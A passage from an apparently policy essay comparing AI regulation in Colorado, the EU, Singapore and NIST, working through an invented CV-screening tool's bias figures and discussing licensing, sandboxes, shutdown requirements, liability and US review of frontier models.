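The larger loss is that the new law doesn't require companies to look for harm to groups, which an explanation given to one applicant can't reveal. Developers must disclose a tool's known risks to the companies that use it, but a developer that never tests for bias will know of fewer risks to disclose. The main reason to test is now the threat of a lawsuit under discrimination law. The new law strengthens that threat a little by dividing fault between developer and deployer and voiding contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

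The attorney general is again the sole enforcer. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience suggests this won't be enough to find violations that companies don't disclose.

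California's rules on automated decisions will start on the same day as Colorado's new law, 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement. A company can avoid them by having a trained person who analyses the output and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law also covers tools that assist a person, so companies there have less room to argue, as New York's employers could, that the law doesn't cover their tools.

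### Which rules apply in December 2026

Local Law 144 is in force in New York. Colorado's new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and most of it, including the repeal of the 2024 Act's provisions, takes effect only on that date. Read literally, the 2024 Act's duties have applied since 30 June 2026, when they were due to start, although Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) takes the view that the Act will never take effect. The disagreement matters little in practice, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act and the court's order protects companies from penalties for this period.

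According to Chambers and Partners, the attorney general also agreed not to enforce any replacement for the old Act until the court rules on an injunction, which xAI has 28 days to request after the state adopts its final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules a first draft of those rules for August, a hearing for 26 October and adoption before the law takes effect.

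The arguments over the draft rules resemble those over the EU's delay. The US Chamber of Commerce wants businesses to have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) says this offer is too vague to plan around. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

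### Assessments inside the federal government

The federal government opposes Colorado's approach to discrimination but requires its own agencies to complete impact assessments. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as who receives a government benefit. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its purpose, expected benefits, data quality and possible effects on the public. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who run it and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, and it relies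 on the government to supervise itself, so even good compliance would be weak evidence of how a company would treat the same duties under the EU AI Act.

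## One hiring tool under the three instruments

Suppose a company develops a program that reads CVs and shortlists applicants, and sells it to private employers in Singapore, Germany and the United States. Before release, it runs the program on 1,000 old applications, half from men and half from women. The program shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women, or 40% and 24%. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

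impact ratio = 24% / 40% = 0.60

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.50 to 0.73. The program would have to shortlist 160 women alongside its 200 men to reach 0.8, the level American employment lawyers usually look for.

The ratio doesn't show the cause of the gap. Suppose the managers who first read these applications marked 250 of the men and 150 of the women as suitable, and the program shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants of each sex and nobody else. The shortlist would also have 200 men and 120 women. The developer could argue that its program treats suitable men and women alike. But if the managers underrated women, the program has learned to repeat their mistake. Comparing the shortlisting rates of suitable men and women can't detect this, because suitability is defined by the managers' marks.

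### Selling the tool in Singapore

Singapore's 2020 framework mainly addresses the employer, because PDPC directs most of its advice at organisations that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. The framework therefore affects the developer mostly through its customers' questions. PDPC suggests that employers may need to ask a supplier about the training data, the features in the model and their weights, the role of people in decisions, and the safeguards against bias. An employer that asks about bias should learn of the 0.60 ratio, but otherwise it may not.

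Testing by demographic group is the most useful of the five data practices here, and the developer has already done it. Tracing the data's lineage would also show whose hiring decisions the program learned from. The program could pass PDPC's check that changing only the sex on a CV doesn't change the result, and still have a ratio of 0.60. If it marks applicants down for career breaks, it will disadvantage women whatever sex is listed on the CV.

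The employer then rates the probability and severity of harm. If it defines harm as a good applicant losing a chance at a job, it will probably rate the severity high and keep a human in the loop. That person would need to read some of the rejected CVs, because a recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't help the women the program left out. The employer records its reasoning in a risk impact assessment.

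The advice on disclosure fits job applicants less well because PDPC wrote most of it for consumers. It encourages organisations to tell people that they use AI, explain the AI's decisions and consider letting people opt out. PDPC also suggests giving individuals a way to request a review of important AI decisions about them, which an employer could easily offer to applicants. It advises regular monitoring and tuning after release, so that the model reflects changes in the people it assesses.

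The developer may sell the tool with a ratio of 0.60. The framework sets no minimum, and neither the developer nor the employer has to follow it.

### The rule pymetrics set for itself

The framework does contain a number, in its description of pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through games. To build a model for a client, pymetrics has the client's best employees play the games, profiles their traits and checks the profile with the client's HR department. It then measures applicants against the profile.

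According to PDPC, pymetrics releases a model only if it passes the four-fifths rule, so a model that selects 50 of 100 men must select at least 40 of 100 women. If pymetrics finds bias before or after release, it adjusts the model while trying to preserve its ability to predict who will do well. It also tests the model's decisions on real applicants.

The invented CV tool would fail this test. If employers wanted the shortlist to stay at 320 people, the developer would have to change it from 200 men and 120 women to at most 177 men and at least 143 women. At least 23 men would lose their places, so the developer would need to be able to explain why the new shortlist was better, for instance because the tool had penalised career breaks that don't affect performance.

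PDPC presents the rule as an example of how one company manages bias and doesn't recommend it to others. The description contains no test results, so it is better evidence of pymetrics' stated policy than of its models' fairness. A client's best employees may mostly be men, which could be a problem. Pymetrics responds that the traits it measures, such as attention span, are generally stable across gender, racial and age groups.

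The rule can also miss a gap because pymetrics compares groups within one category at a time, such as gender or ethnicity. Suppose equal numbers of majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women apply, and a model passes 35% of the minority women and 50% of each other group. Women as a whole pass at 42.5%, which is 0.85 times the rate for men, and minority applicants as a whole pass at 0.85 times the majority rate. The model meets the four-fifths rule in both categories, although minority women pass at only 0.70 times the rate of the other groups. New York's bias audits would reveal this gap because they compare groups defined by both gender and ethnicity.

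### Selling the tool in Germany

In the EU, the developer can't choose whether its tool counts as high-risk. Annex III lists the selection of job applicants, and the tool profiles people, which rules out the Article 6(3) exemption. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the main duties for employment systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act's high-risk rules don't prevent the developer from selling the tool in Germany with a ratio of 0.60.

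From that date, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to check its data for bias, reduce any bias it finds, and use data that suit German applicants. A program trained on American and Singaporean CVs might undervalue a German apprenticeship, for example.

The developer needs no special permission to compare men and women, because sex is not one of the sensitive categories that the GDPR protects most strictly. Ethnic origin and health are in those categories, so the developer would have to meet the strict conditions in Article 4a of the EU AI Act to compare ethnic groups or applicants with and without a disability. As a result, it could easily learn much more about sex discrimination in its product than about other kinds.

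Article 9 requires the developer to set its test thresholds in advance. The tool would fail a minimum ratio of 0.8 and pass one of 0.5, though an authority could ask why the developer thought 0.5 was suitable for hiring. Whatever the threshold, the developer must reduce the gap through design as far as technically feasible. If career breaks explain much of the gap and don't help predict performance, the developer should stop the tool from counting them.

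The developer therefore can't lawfully sell the tool while ignoring the result, but the ratio of 0.60 doesn't by itself bar the sale. If a gap remains after all feasible improvements, the developer decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and an authority can later disagree. The developer must also meet EU accessibility requirements, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text of the Act.

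The employer has its own duties under Article 26. Besides appointing competent people to oversee the tool, it must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the tool at the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. It must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend the tool and inform the developer and the authority.

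Article 26 doesn't require the employer to tell applicants the impact ratio. A woman who applies for a job will know that software assessed her, but not that it shortlisted women much less often than men in testing.

A private German employer generally has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment only if it provides a public service. A private hospital would therefore need one to screen nurses with the tool, but a car manufacturer could screen engineers without one. The nurses and engineers face the same risk of unfair rejection, so the distinction makes little sense for hiring. The car manufacturer may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, for which it must use the information the developer supplies.

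An employer can also take on the developer's duties without writing any code. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A German employer that used a general chatbot to rank CVs would probably meet the third condition. It would then need its own technical documentation, tests and conformity assessment. The chatbot's original provider would have to help, unless it had clearly specified that the chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system.

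### Selling the tool in the United States

The NIST framework is voluntary for both the developer and the employer. In the Map function, the developer documents the tool's purpose, the applicable laws and how much risk the developer is willing to tolerate. The developer also checks whether the tool measures applicants' ability to do the job or only their resemblance to people employers hired before.

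NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, and hiring with the CV tool could involve all of them. Systemic bias can arise if employers have long preferred men and the records reflect this. Computational and statistical bias can arise if the training data contain too few women. Human-cognitive bias can arise if recruiters trust the program's choices too readily. Adding more women's CVs to the training data would help only with statistical bias, and might make little difference if managers had marked those CVs unfairly too. NIST also warns that removing harmful bias doesn't necessarily make a system fair. A program could shortlist men and women equally and still be unusable for people with certain disabilities.

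In the Measure function, the developer evaluates fairness and documents the result. NIST's suggested measures include the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk*. For the CV tool, they give very different answers:

statistical parity difference = 40% − 24% = 16 percentage points

equal opportunity difference = 80% − 80% = 0

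The first figure compares all applicants, and the second only those the managers had marked as suitable. A developer that wanted a good result could report the zero and leave out the 16. Publishing both figures, and explaining who decided which applicants were suitable, would give employers a much better idea of the risk.

In the Manage function, the developer decides whether to go ahead and how to respond to the gap. NIST sets no minimum ratio, but its *Framing Risk* (2023) says organisations should define their own risk tolerance only where no established guidelines exist. American hiring already has one, the four-fifths rule. A developer following NIST's advice would therefore have good reason to start from 0.8, or at least to explain why it chose a lower figure.

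The developer could put this minimum in a hiring profile, which NIST mentions as an example of how users might adapt the framework to a particular setting. The profile could require a ratio of at least 0.8 for each release, and an employer could make the profile part of the contract. Without such a contract, the employer has no means of enforcing the minimum under the framework.

If the developer sells the tool, it should document the remaining risk for the employers and recruiters who use it. The monitoring plan should include a way for people to appeal and for someone to override the tool. But because the framework is voluntary, the developer may sell the tool with a ratio of 0.60 without doing any of this. An employer in New York City might have to publish its audited ratio but could keep using the tool.

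### The duties side by side

| | Singapore's 2020 framework | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Know their source, check their quality and, where applicable, test by group | The developer must look for bias, act on it and use data that suit German applicants | Document the choice of data and check that they measure ability |
| Risk assessment | The employer rates the probability and severity of harm | The developer must identify and evaluate risks to health, safety and rights | Estimate the likelihood and size of each impact |
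| Impact assessment | A risk impact assessment, reviewed periodically | A conformity assessment by the developer; usually no rights assessment by a private employer | No single document; spread over Map, Measure and Manage |
| Mitigation | Reduce risks and prepare for failure | The developer must reduce the gap through design as far as technically feasible | Mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk |
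| Disclosure | Consider telling people about the AI and offering a review | The developer must instruct employers; employers must inform workers and applicants | Document remaining risks for buyers and users; tell affected people about errors |
| Monitoring | Review and tune the model regularly | Developer and employer must both monitor the tool | Monitor the tool, with a process for appeals |
| Sale with a ratio of 0.60 | Allowed | Allowed only after feasible improvements, if the developer judges the remaining risk acceptable | Allowed |
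| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who judges acceptable risk | The company | The developer first, then possibly an authority | The company |
| Who sees the assessment | The company and anyone it chooses to show | Authorities, on request | The company and anyone it chooses to show |
| What happens on failure | No penalty under the framework | Correction, withdrawal or recall, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No penalty under the framework |

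Laws on discrimination and data protection apply separately from all three instruments. The amended Act leaves the GDPR in force, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. A CE mark wouldn't protect a German employer from a claim of sex discrimination. The impact ratio would help a rejected woman bring such a claim, if she could find out what it was. The employer could respond that the tool selected people by their ability to do the job, but would then have to defend the managers' marks the tool relied on.

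### Official mappings between the instruments

Governments have published their own comparisons, which NIST calls crosswalks. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA matched the categories of the NIST framework with items in AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework (NIST, 2023). MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* describes this as the first such exercise either government had completed with another.

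The crosswalk covers AI Verify, not the Model Framework, so it is only indirect evidence for Kaminski's comparison. The matches are also loose. Measure 2, the NIST category that includes fairness testing, corresponds to items under all eleven of AI Verify's principles. A company that has gone through AI Verify can use the crosswalk to find records it could reuse for NIST, but it still has to check whether those records address the matching NIST items.

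The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the crosswalk matches AI Verify's checks on a company's procedures but not its technical tests, because the NIST framework has no testing software to match them with. Those tests are the most important part for the CV tool. The developer could still run AI Verify's fairness test and use the result for NIST's outcome on bias, but neither framework sets a pass mark.

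IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) extended the exercise to NIST's profile for generative AI. This would be relevant if the developer rebuilt its tool on a language model that summarized each applicant.

The link to EU law is much weaker. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists a January 2023 comparison between NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI and several other texts, including the proposed EU AI Act, but it lists none with the final Act. NIST also cautions that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean either text fully covers the other. A developer that used the 2023 comparison to prepare for selling in Germany would be working from a draft whose requirements on data, among other things, have since changed.

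### Where the rules converge and where EU law departs

The CV tool example largely supports Kaminski's thesis about the content of the rules. Under each instrument, somebody examines the data, assesses the possible harm, tries to reduce it, keeps records and discloses something. A developer that prepared its tool for Germany could reuse much of the work in Singapore and the United States. The instruments also share a gap, since none sets a minimum impact ratio and each lets a company make the first judgement about the tool's ratio of 0.60.

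A developer that met the EU requirements would still have more to do under the voluntary frameworks. Singapore and NIST both advise companies to consider whether they need AI at all, and NIST also recommends consulting affected communities where necessary. Articles 9 and 10 require neither. An employer with 30 applicants a year might well decide that it doesn't need AI and have someone read the CVs instead.

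EU law differs from the other two mainly when a company does the work badly. A German authority can demand the developer's documentation, reject its judgement about the gap and order the tool off the market. PDPC and NIST have no such powers under their frameworks. The difference matters little for a developer that applies a rule like pymetrics', because it would fix the gap before selling anywhere. But a careless developer could sell the tool with the gap unfixed in Singapore and the United States without breaching either framework.

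A hiring tool is also a favourable example for the thesis, because it is on the EU's high-risk list. If the company sold a song recommender instead, the Singapore and NIST frameworks would still offer a full process for managing risk, but the AI Act would impose hardly any duties. The three instruments therefore set out similar duties for high-risk systems but not for most others.

The difference is smaller for now. In December 2026, the developer can sell its CV tool in all three countries with a ratio of 0.60 and without completing any of the assessments in the table. If it starts selling the tool in Germany before December 2027, the exemption for systems already on the market will also cover later sales of the same version to private employers.

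## Tools and remedies the instruments leave out

The developer of the invented CV tool does not need permission to sell it, and an applicant it wrongly rejects gets little help from any of the three instruments. Regulators of medicines, food and banks have stronger tools. In 2023 Kaminski listed tools that AI rules mostly left out, including licences, sandboxes, fail-safe modes and performance standards. The EU's bans and post-market monitoring were already exceptions. The rules also did little to compensate people or let them contest a decision.

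### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a product is illegal until a regulator approves it. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, for example, it has to run trials and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use.

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", which would approve algorithms before companies distributed them widely. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale later suggested a modified version, "unlawfulness by default", for certain AI systems. The developer would have to show that its system was not harmful, and could then either seek approval or certify the system itself and be accountable for the certificate.

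Both proposals would shift the burden of proof. From December 2027, a German authority that wants to stop the CV tool will need a reason to reject the developer's judgement about the gap between men and women. If the tool were unlawful by default, the developer would have to justify it, and any doubt about whether managers had underrated women would count against the sale.

None of the three instruments requires a true licence. The EU AI Act comes closest for AI in products such as medical devices, which often need an outside inspection. The developer of the CV tool will assess its own product, an arrangement Kaminski describes as "ultra-lite" licensing.

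Licensing makes most sense for harm that is hard to see after release, such as unfair scoring, and for products that may not work at all. Kaminski's example is hiring software that claims to analyse an applicant's emotions or personality, a claim with no scientific basis. If a licence required evidence that the software works, the company selling it could not get one.

The main drawback of licensing is that regulators make mistakes too. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 systems, of which 100 are harmful, and refuses 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the others. It would keep 80 harmful systems off the market, along with 90 good ones. If 500 of the 1,000 were harmful, the same regulator would stop 400 harmful systems and only 50 good ones. This favours requiring licences for the few uses where systems are most likely to be harmful, rather than for all AI.

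Software also changes more often than drugs. A developer that needed approval for every update might leave known faults in place to avoid the wait. The FDA already authorises AI in medical devices and lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, so this problem has at least a partial solution. Finding enough qualified people to review hiring, credit and welfare software would be harder.

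### Conditional and revocable licences

A regulator can also attach conditions to its approval or withdraw it. It might allow software that predicts reoffending only in courts whose judges have learned about its error rates, or only to plan support after release, not to decide sentences. Such conditions address Kaminski's worry that developers test a system in one setting and undertrained people then use it in another.

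The EU AI Act does some of what a licence would do. The provider states the system's purpose, a company that changes that purpose may take on the provider's duties, and an authority can order a harmful system off the market. But the provider sets the conditions of use itself. The Singapore and NIST frameworks advise companies to set similar limits and give nobody the power to enforce them.

Revocation lets a regulator approve a promising system on limited evidence and correct the decision later. It works only if the regulator learns of problems, so Kaminski recommends spot checks wherever companies report on themselves. Regulators may also hesitate to revoke approval of a system that hospitals or courts depend on. An approval that expired after two years would partly avoid this, because the company would have to justify renewing it.

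### The US review of leading models

In 2026 the US government started to influence when companies could release their most capable models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. This began in April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together. Under Section 3(c), this does not authorize a "mandatory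 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Lutnick relied on export controls, and the public lost access to both models until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE (2026) reported OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release in July.

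Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August but kept it secret. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's 1 September lawsuit to obtain the documents. In November the administration refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

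Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner regards the framework as voluntary in name only because OpenAI accepted limits on its release two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is on the political left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes a "de facto involuntary" system of approval.

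A comparison with drug approval shows how far this is from an ordinary licence:

| | FDA approval of a new drug | US review of leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Yes, by statute | No |
| Test for approval | Published rules | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |
| Power to refuse | Yes | None in the order, but the Commerce Department forced two models off the market |
| Challenge to a refusal | A hearing, then the courts | No published procedure |
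| Products covered | All new drugs | The most capable closed models |

For the few American companies that make such models, the effect is close to requiring a licence. But two cases are weak evidence, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese companies do not need.

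The arrangement has some of the drawbacks of licensing without its usual safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Its legal basis is also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argues that export control law fits the action poorly, partly because the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a wider pattern of governing by broad executive discretion. An official with that much discretion could delay one company's model and clear a competitor's, and outsiders could not tell whether security was the reason.

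There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a published test of hacking ability would be easier to game. That doesn't justify hiding which companies take part or how to object. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law could build on the work already done. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, a mandatory system would need a benchmark that can detect a dangerous model.

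The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This gap is strange because a review before release would be most useful for these models, which nobody can recall after thousands of people have copied them. The review also concerns national security, so it has no bearing on the CV tool. Discrimination and most of the other harms Kaminski wrote about are not yet subject to licensing.

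### Sandboxes

Under the EU AI Act, each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, though it can share one with other countries. The loan company could agree on a plan with the authority, test its program under supervision, and use the authority's report as evidence in its conformity assessment. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines under the Act. It must still pay for any damage it causes others.

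Sandboxes let officials study a new system while the developer can still change it. But officials who have spent a year helping a company may be reluctant to reject its product. People whose applications the system scores are also part of an experiment, so they should be able to have a person redo any decision that goes against them.

Neither Singapore's framework nor NIST's has a sandbox of this kind. Adding one would serve little purpose because companies don't need protection from voluntary guidance, though they could benefit from the supervision. Singapore's assurance pilot partly provided that supervision through private testers.

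### Required shutdown modes

The EU AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system safely, whereas NIST and Singapore only recommend one. Kaminski found that the rules of 2023 made little use of thresholds for shutting a system down, or of emergency training and protocols. The three instruments still set no threshold at which somebody must shut a system down.

A threshold for switching off a tool is hard to choose because measured results vary by chance, especially when few people apply. Suppose an employer must switch off a hiring tool in any month when its impact ratio falls below 0.7. Over the long run, the tool shortlists 40% of men and 32% of women, a ratio of 0.8. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month, the measured ratio will fall below 0.7 by chance in about one month in four. With 1,000 of each, this would happen in about 1% of months. A small employer would therefore need to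 pool several months of results, so a harmful tool would run for longer before being stopped.

Shutting down an AI system can itself cause harm. If an employer switches off its CV-screening system, applicants can wait a week while recruiters read their CVs. But a water company that switches off the system controlling its pumps still has to keep the pumps running. A rule that required an off switch without a tested replacement for the system would protect people poorly.

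Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, by then the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met. A statute would give the government clearer authority than export controls did in June, but a developer's switch can't reach copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

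### Numerical performance standards

A performance standard sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. Environmental law often works this way, for example by limiting a car's emissions without prescribing its engine. None of the three instruments sets a numerical standard for accuracy or fairness, and Kaminski observes that regulators have largely chosen not to define their terms. The Washington State bill, by contrast, would have had officials define "systemic discrimination" through public rulemaking, in consultation with the groups affected.

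A numerical limit would give an authority a definite standard to enforce and spare honest companies the guesswork. It could also encourage companies to do no more than the law requires. If the legal minimum were 0.8, a developer whose tool has a ratio of 0.95 might let it fall towards that level. Companies can also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A hiring tool tuned to the official test data could similarly pass the test but fail with real applicants, so a regulator would also have to measure results in use.

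Since 2023, lawmakers have introduced the EU's compute threshold and the classified American benchmark to determine which models get extra scrutiny. Neither limits how much harm a product may do to people.

Where no limit is defensible yet, Kaminski suggests requiring companies to imagine several worst cases, plan for them and test their systems against past crises. A loan company, for example, could run its program on records from the 2008 financial crisis to see which borrowers it would have turned away. This modest duty would fit into the risk assessments companies already do.

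### Compensation

A regulator can fine the developer of a discriminatory tool, but the money doesn't go to the applicants the tool rejected. They have to sue for compensation, and none of the three instruments gives them a right to damages.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier. It would have applied to claims under national laws that require proof of fault. If a claim was plausible, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. A rejected borrower, for example, might have obtained the loan company's bias tests. If the claimant then proved a breach of a relevant duty, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output. Opponents thought the proposal unnecessary alongside new rules on product liability, and the Commission withdrew it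 in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 is due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

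The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal files. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss don't count by themselves. A patient injured by a surgical robot can therefore claim under the directive, but a woman who misses out on a job because of the CV tool can't. She would have to rely on discrimination law, under which the employer has to disprove discrimination only after she has presented facts that suggest it. The impact ratio could be one of those facts, but she can't see it.

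American law has a similar gap. Kaminski notes that people are likely to be able to sue when AI causes physical harm, but much less likely when it violates their privacy, discriminates against them or makes ordinary errors.

The case against broader liability is that fear of lawsuits can drive useful products off the market. This happened with childhood vaccines in the United States, and in 1986 Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays for listed injuries without proof of fault. Kaminski mentions a proposal for a similar scheme for self-driving cars. It could work for cars because an injury is visible and has medical costs. It would work poorly for hiring because nobody can say which of 500 rejected applicants would have got the job.

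### The right to challenge a decision

The draft EU AI Act gave no rights to the people AI systems assess. The EU's data protection authorities called this a "blind spot", and Kaminski found the omission odd in a law meant largely to protect human rights. The final Act added two such rights.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't require it to investigate each one or give the complainant a decision.

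Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start to apply.

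Neither article entitles anybody to a new decision. The GDPR lets people demand human intervention and contest the result, but only when a decision is made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The rule would not cover an employer whose recruiter really reads the CVs, so a rejected applicant could get an explanation under Article 86 but have no right to a review. In Singapore and under the NIST framework, the company chooses whether to review a decision.

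Reviews cost money, but less than companies might fear. If a large employer rejects 10,000 applicants, 5% of them ask for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the total is 125 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person. A better objection is that an applicant can't see a pattern in a single decision, though comparing explanations can help. If a union collected 50 explanations and found career breaks mentioned in most of those sent to women, it would have the beginnings of a discrimination case. Kaminski values individual rights partly because they provide this kind of check on companies and regulators when the public can see little else.

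### What lawsuits bring to light

Lawsuits also produce information, because in American courts each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has shown that lawyers who stand to earn a share of the damages sometimes uncover facts that regulators missed, and that public anger then pushes the regulators to act. Douglas Kysar describes a similar process in environmental law.

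The chemical company DuPont is a well-known example. In 1999 the lawyer Robert Bilott sued it on behalf of a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying. DuPont had to hand over internal files, and Bilott learned from them that the company had known for years about the dangers of the chemical PFOA. He sent the evidence to the Environmental Protection Agency in 2001, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million over its failure to report what it knew.

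Something similar has begun with hiring software. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday for discrimination, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants. The judge also ordered Workday to identify employers that had switched on certain AI features, a list that New York City's regulators and the Cornell students had no way to get.

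Lawsuits are an unreliable source of information. Lawyers choose cases that may pay well, and many cases end in confidential settlements. Companies that expect to be sued may also put less in writing.

### Secrecy, candour and public participation

Critics of private assessments argue that a company that assesses itself in secret will usually excuse its own conduct. The people most likely to disagree, such as Grab's drivers, never see the company's reasoning.

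Companies argue that engineers will be less candid in a document that a hostile lawyer may read. Audits in New York appear to be published selectively, which partly supports this argument.

Aviation provides better evidence that confidentiality encourages candour. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, many about mistakes that nobody else would have discovered.

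But NASA protects the people who admit errors by removing their names, and it publishes many of the reports so that every airline can learn from one crew's mistake. A secret impact assessment protects the company instead. The need for candour is therefore a good reason to withhold engineers' names and early drafts, but not test results or the final reasons for accepting a risk. Companies could publish these results and reasons and give the full file to a regulator. The law would also have to require the tests, because otherwise the easiest way for a company to avoid publishing a bad result would be not to test.

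If a company only publishes its assessment, people can object only after it has decided. Kaminski wants a wider range of people to help decide which harms matter. The final EU AI Act doesn't require companies to consult the people affected, but it creates an advisory forum that includes civil society. The forum advises the Commission and EU countries on applying the law but doesn't review companies' assessments.

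Consulting on every update would be too slow, and the people who take part may mainly represent well-organised groups. Regulators could reduce both problems by consulting on questions that apply to many products, such as which definition of fairness hiring tools should meet.

### Subjects left out altogether

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however dangerous they are and even if a private company makes them. EU governments regard these matters as their own responsibility, and international humanitarian law still limits how armies use weapons. A military drone that selects targets can be exempt from risk management duties that will apply to exam-marking software. If police later use the drone's software to follow suspects, the Act applies to that use.

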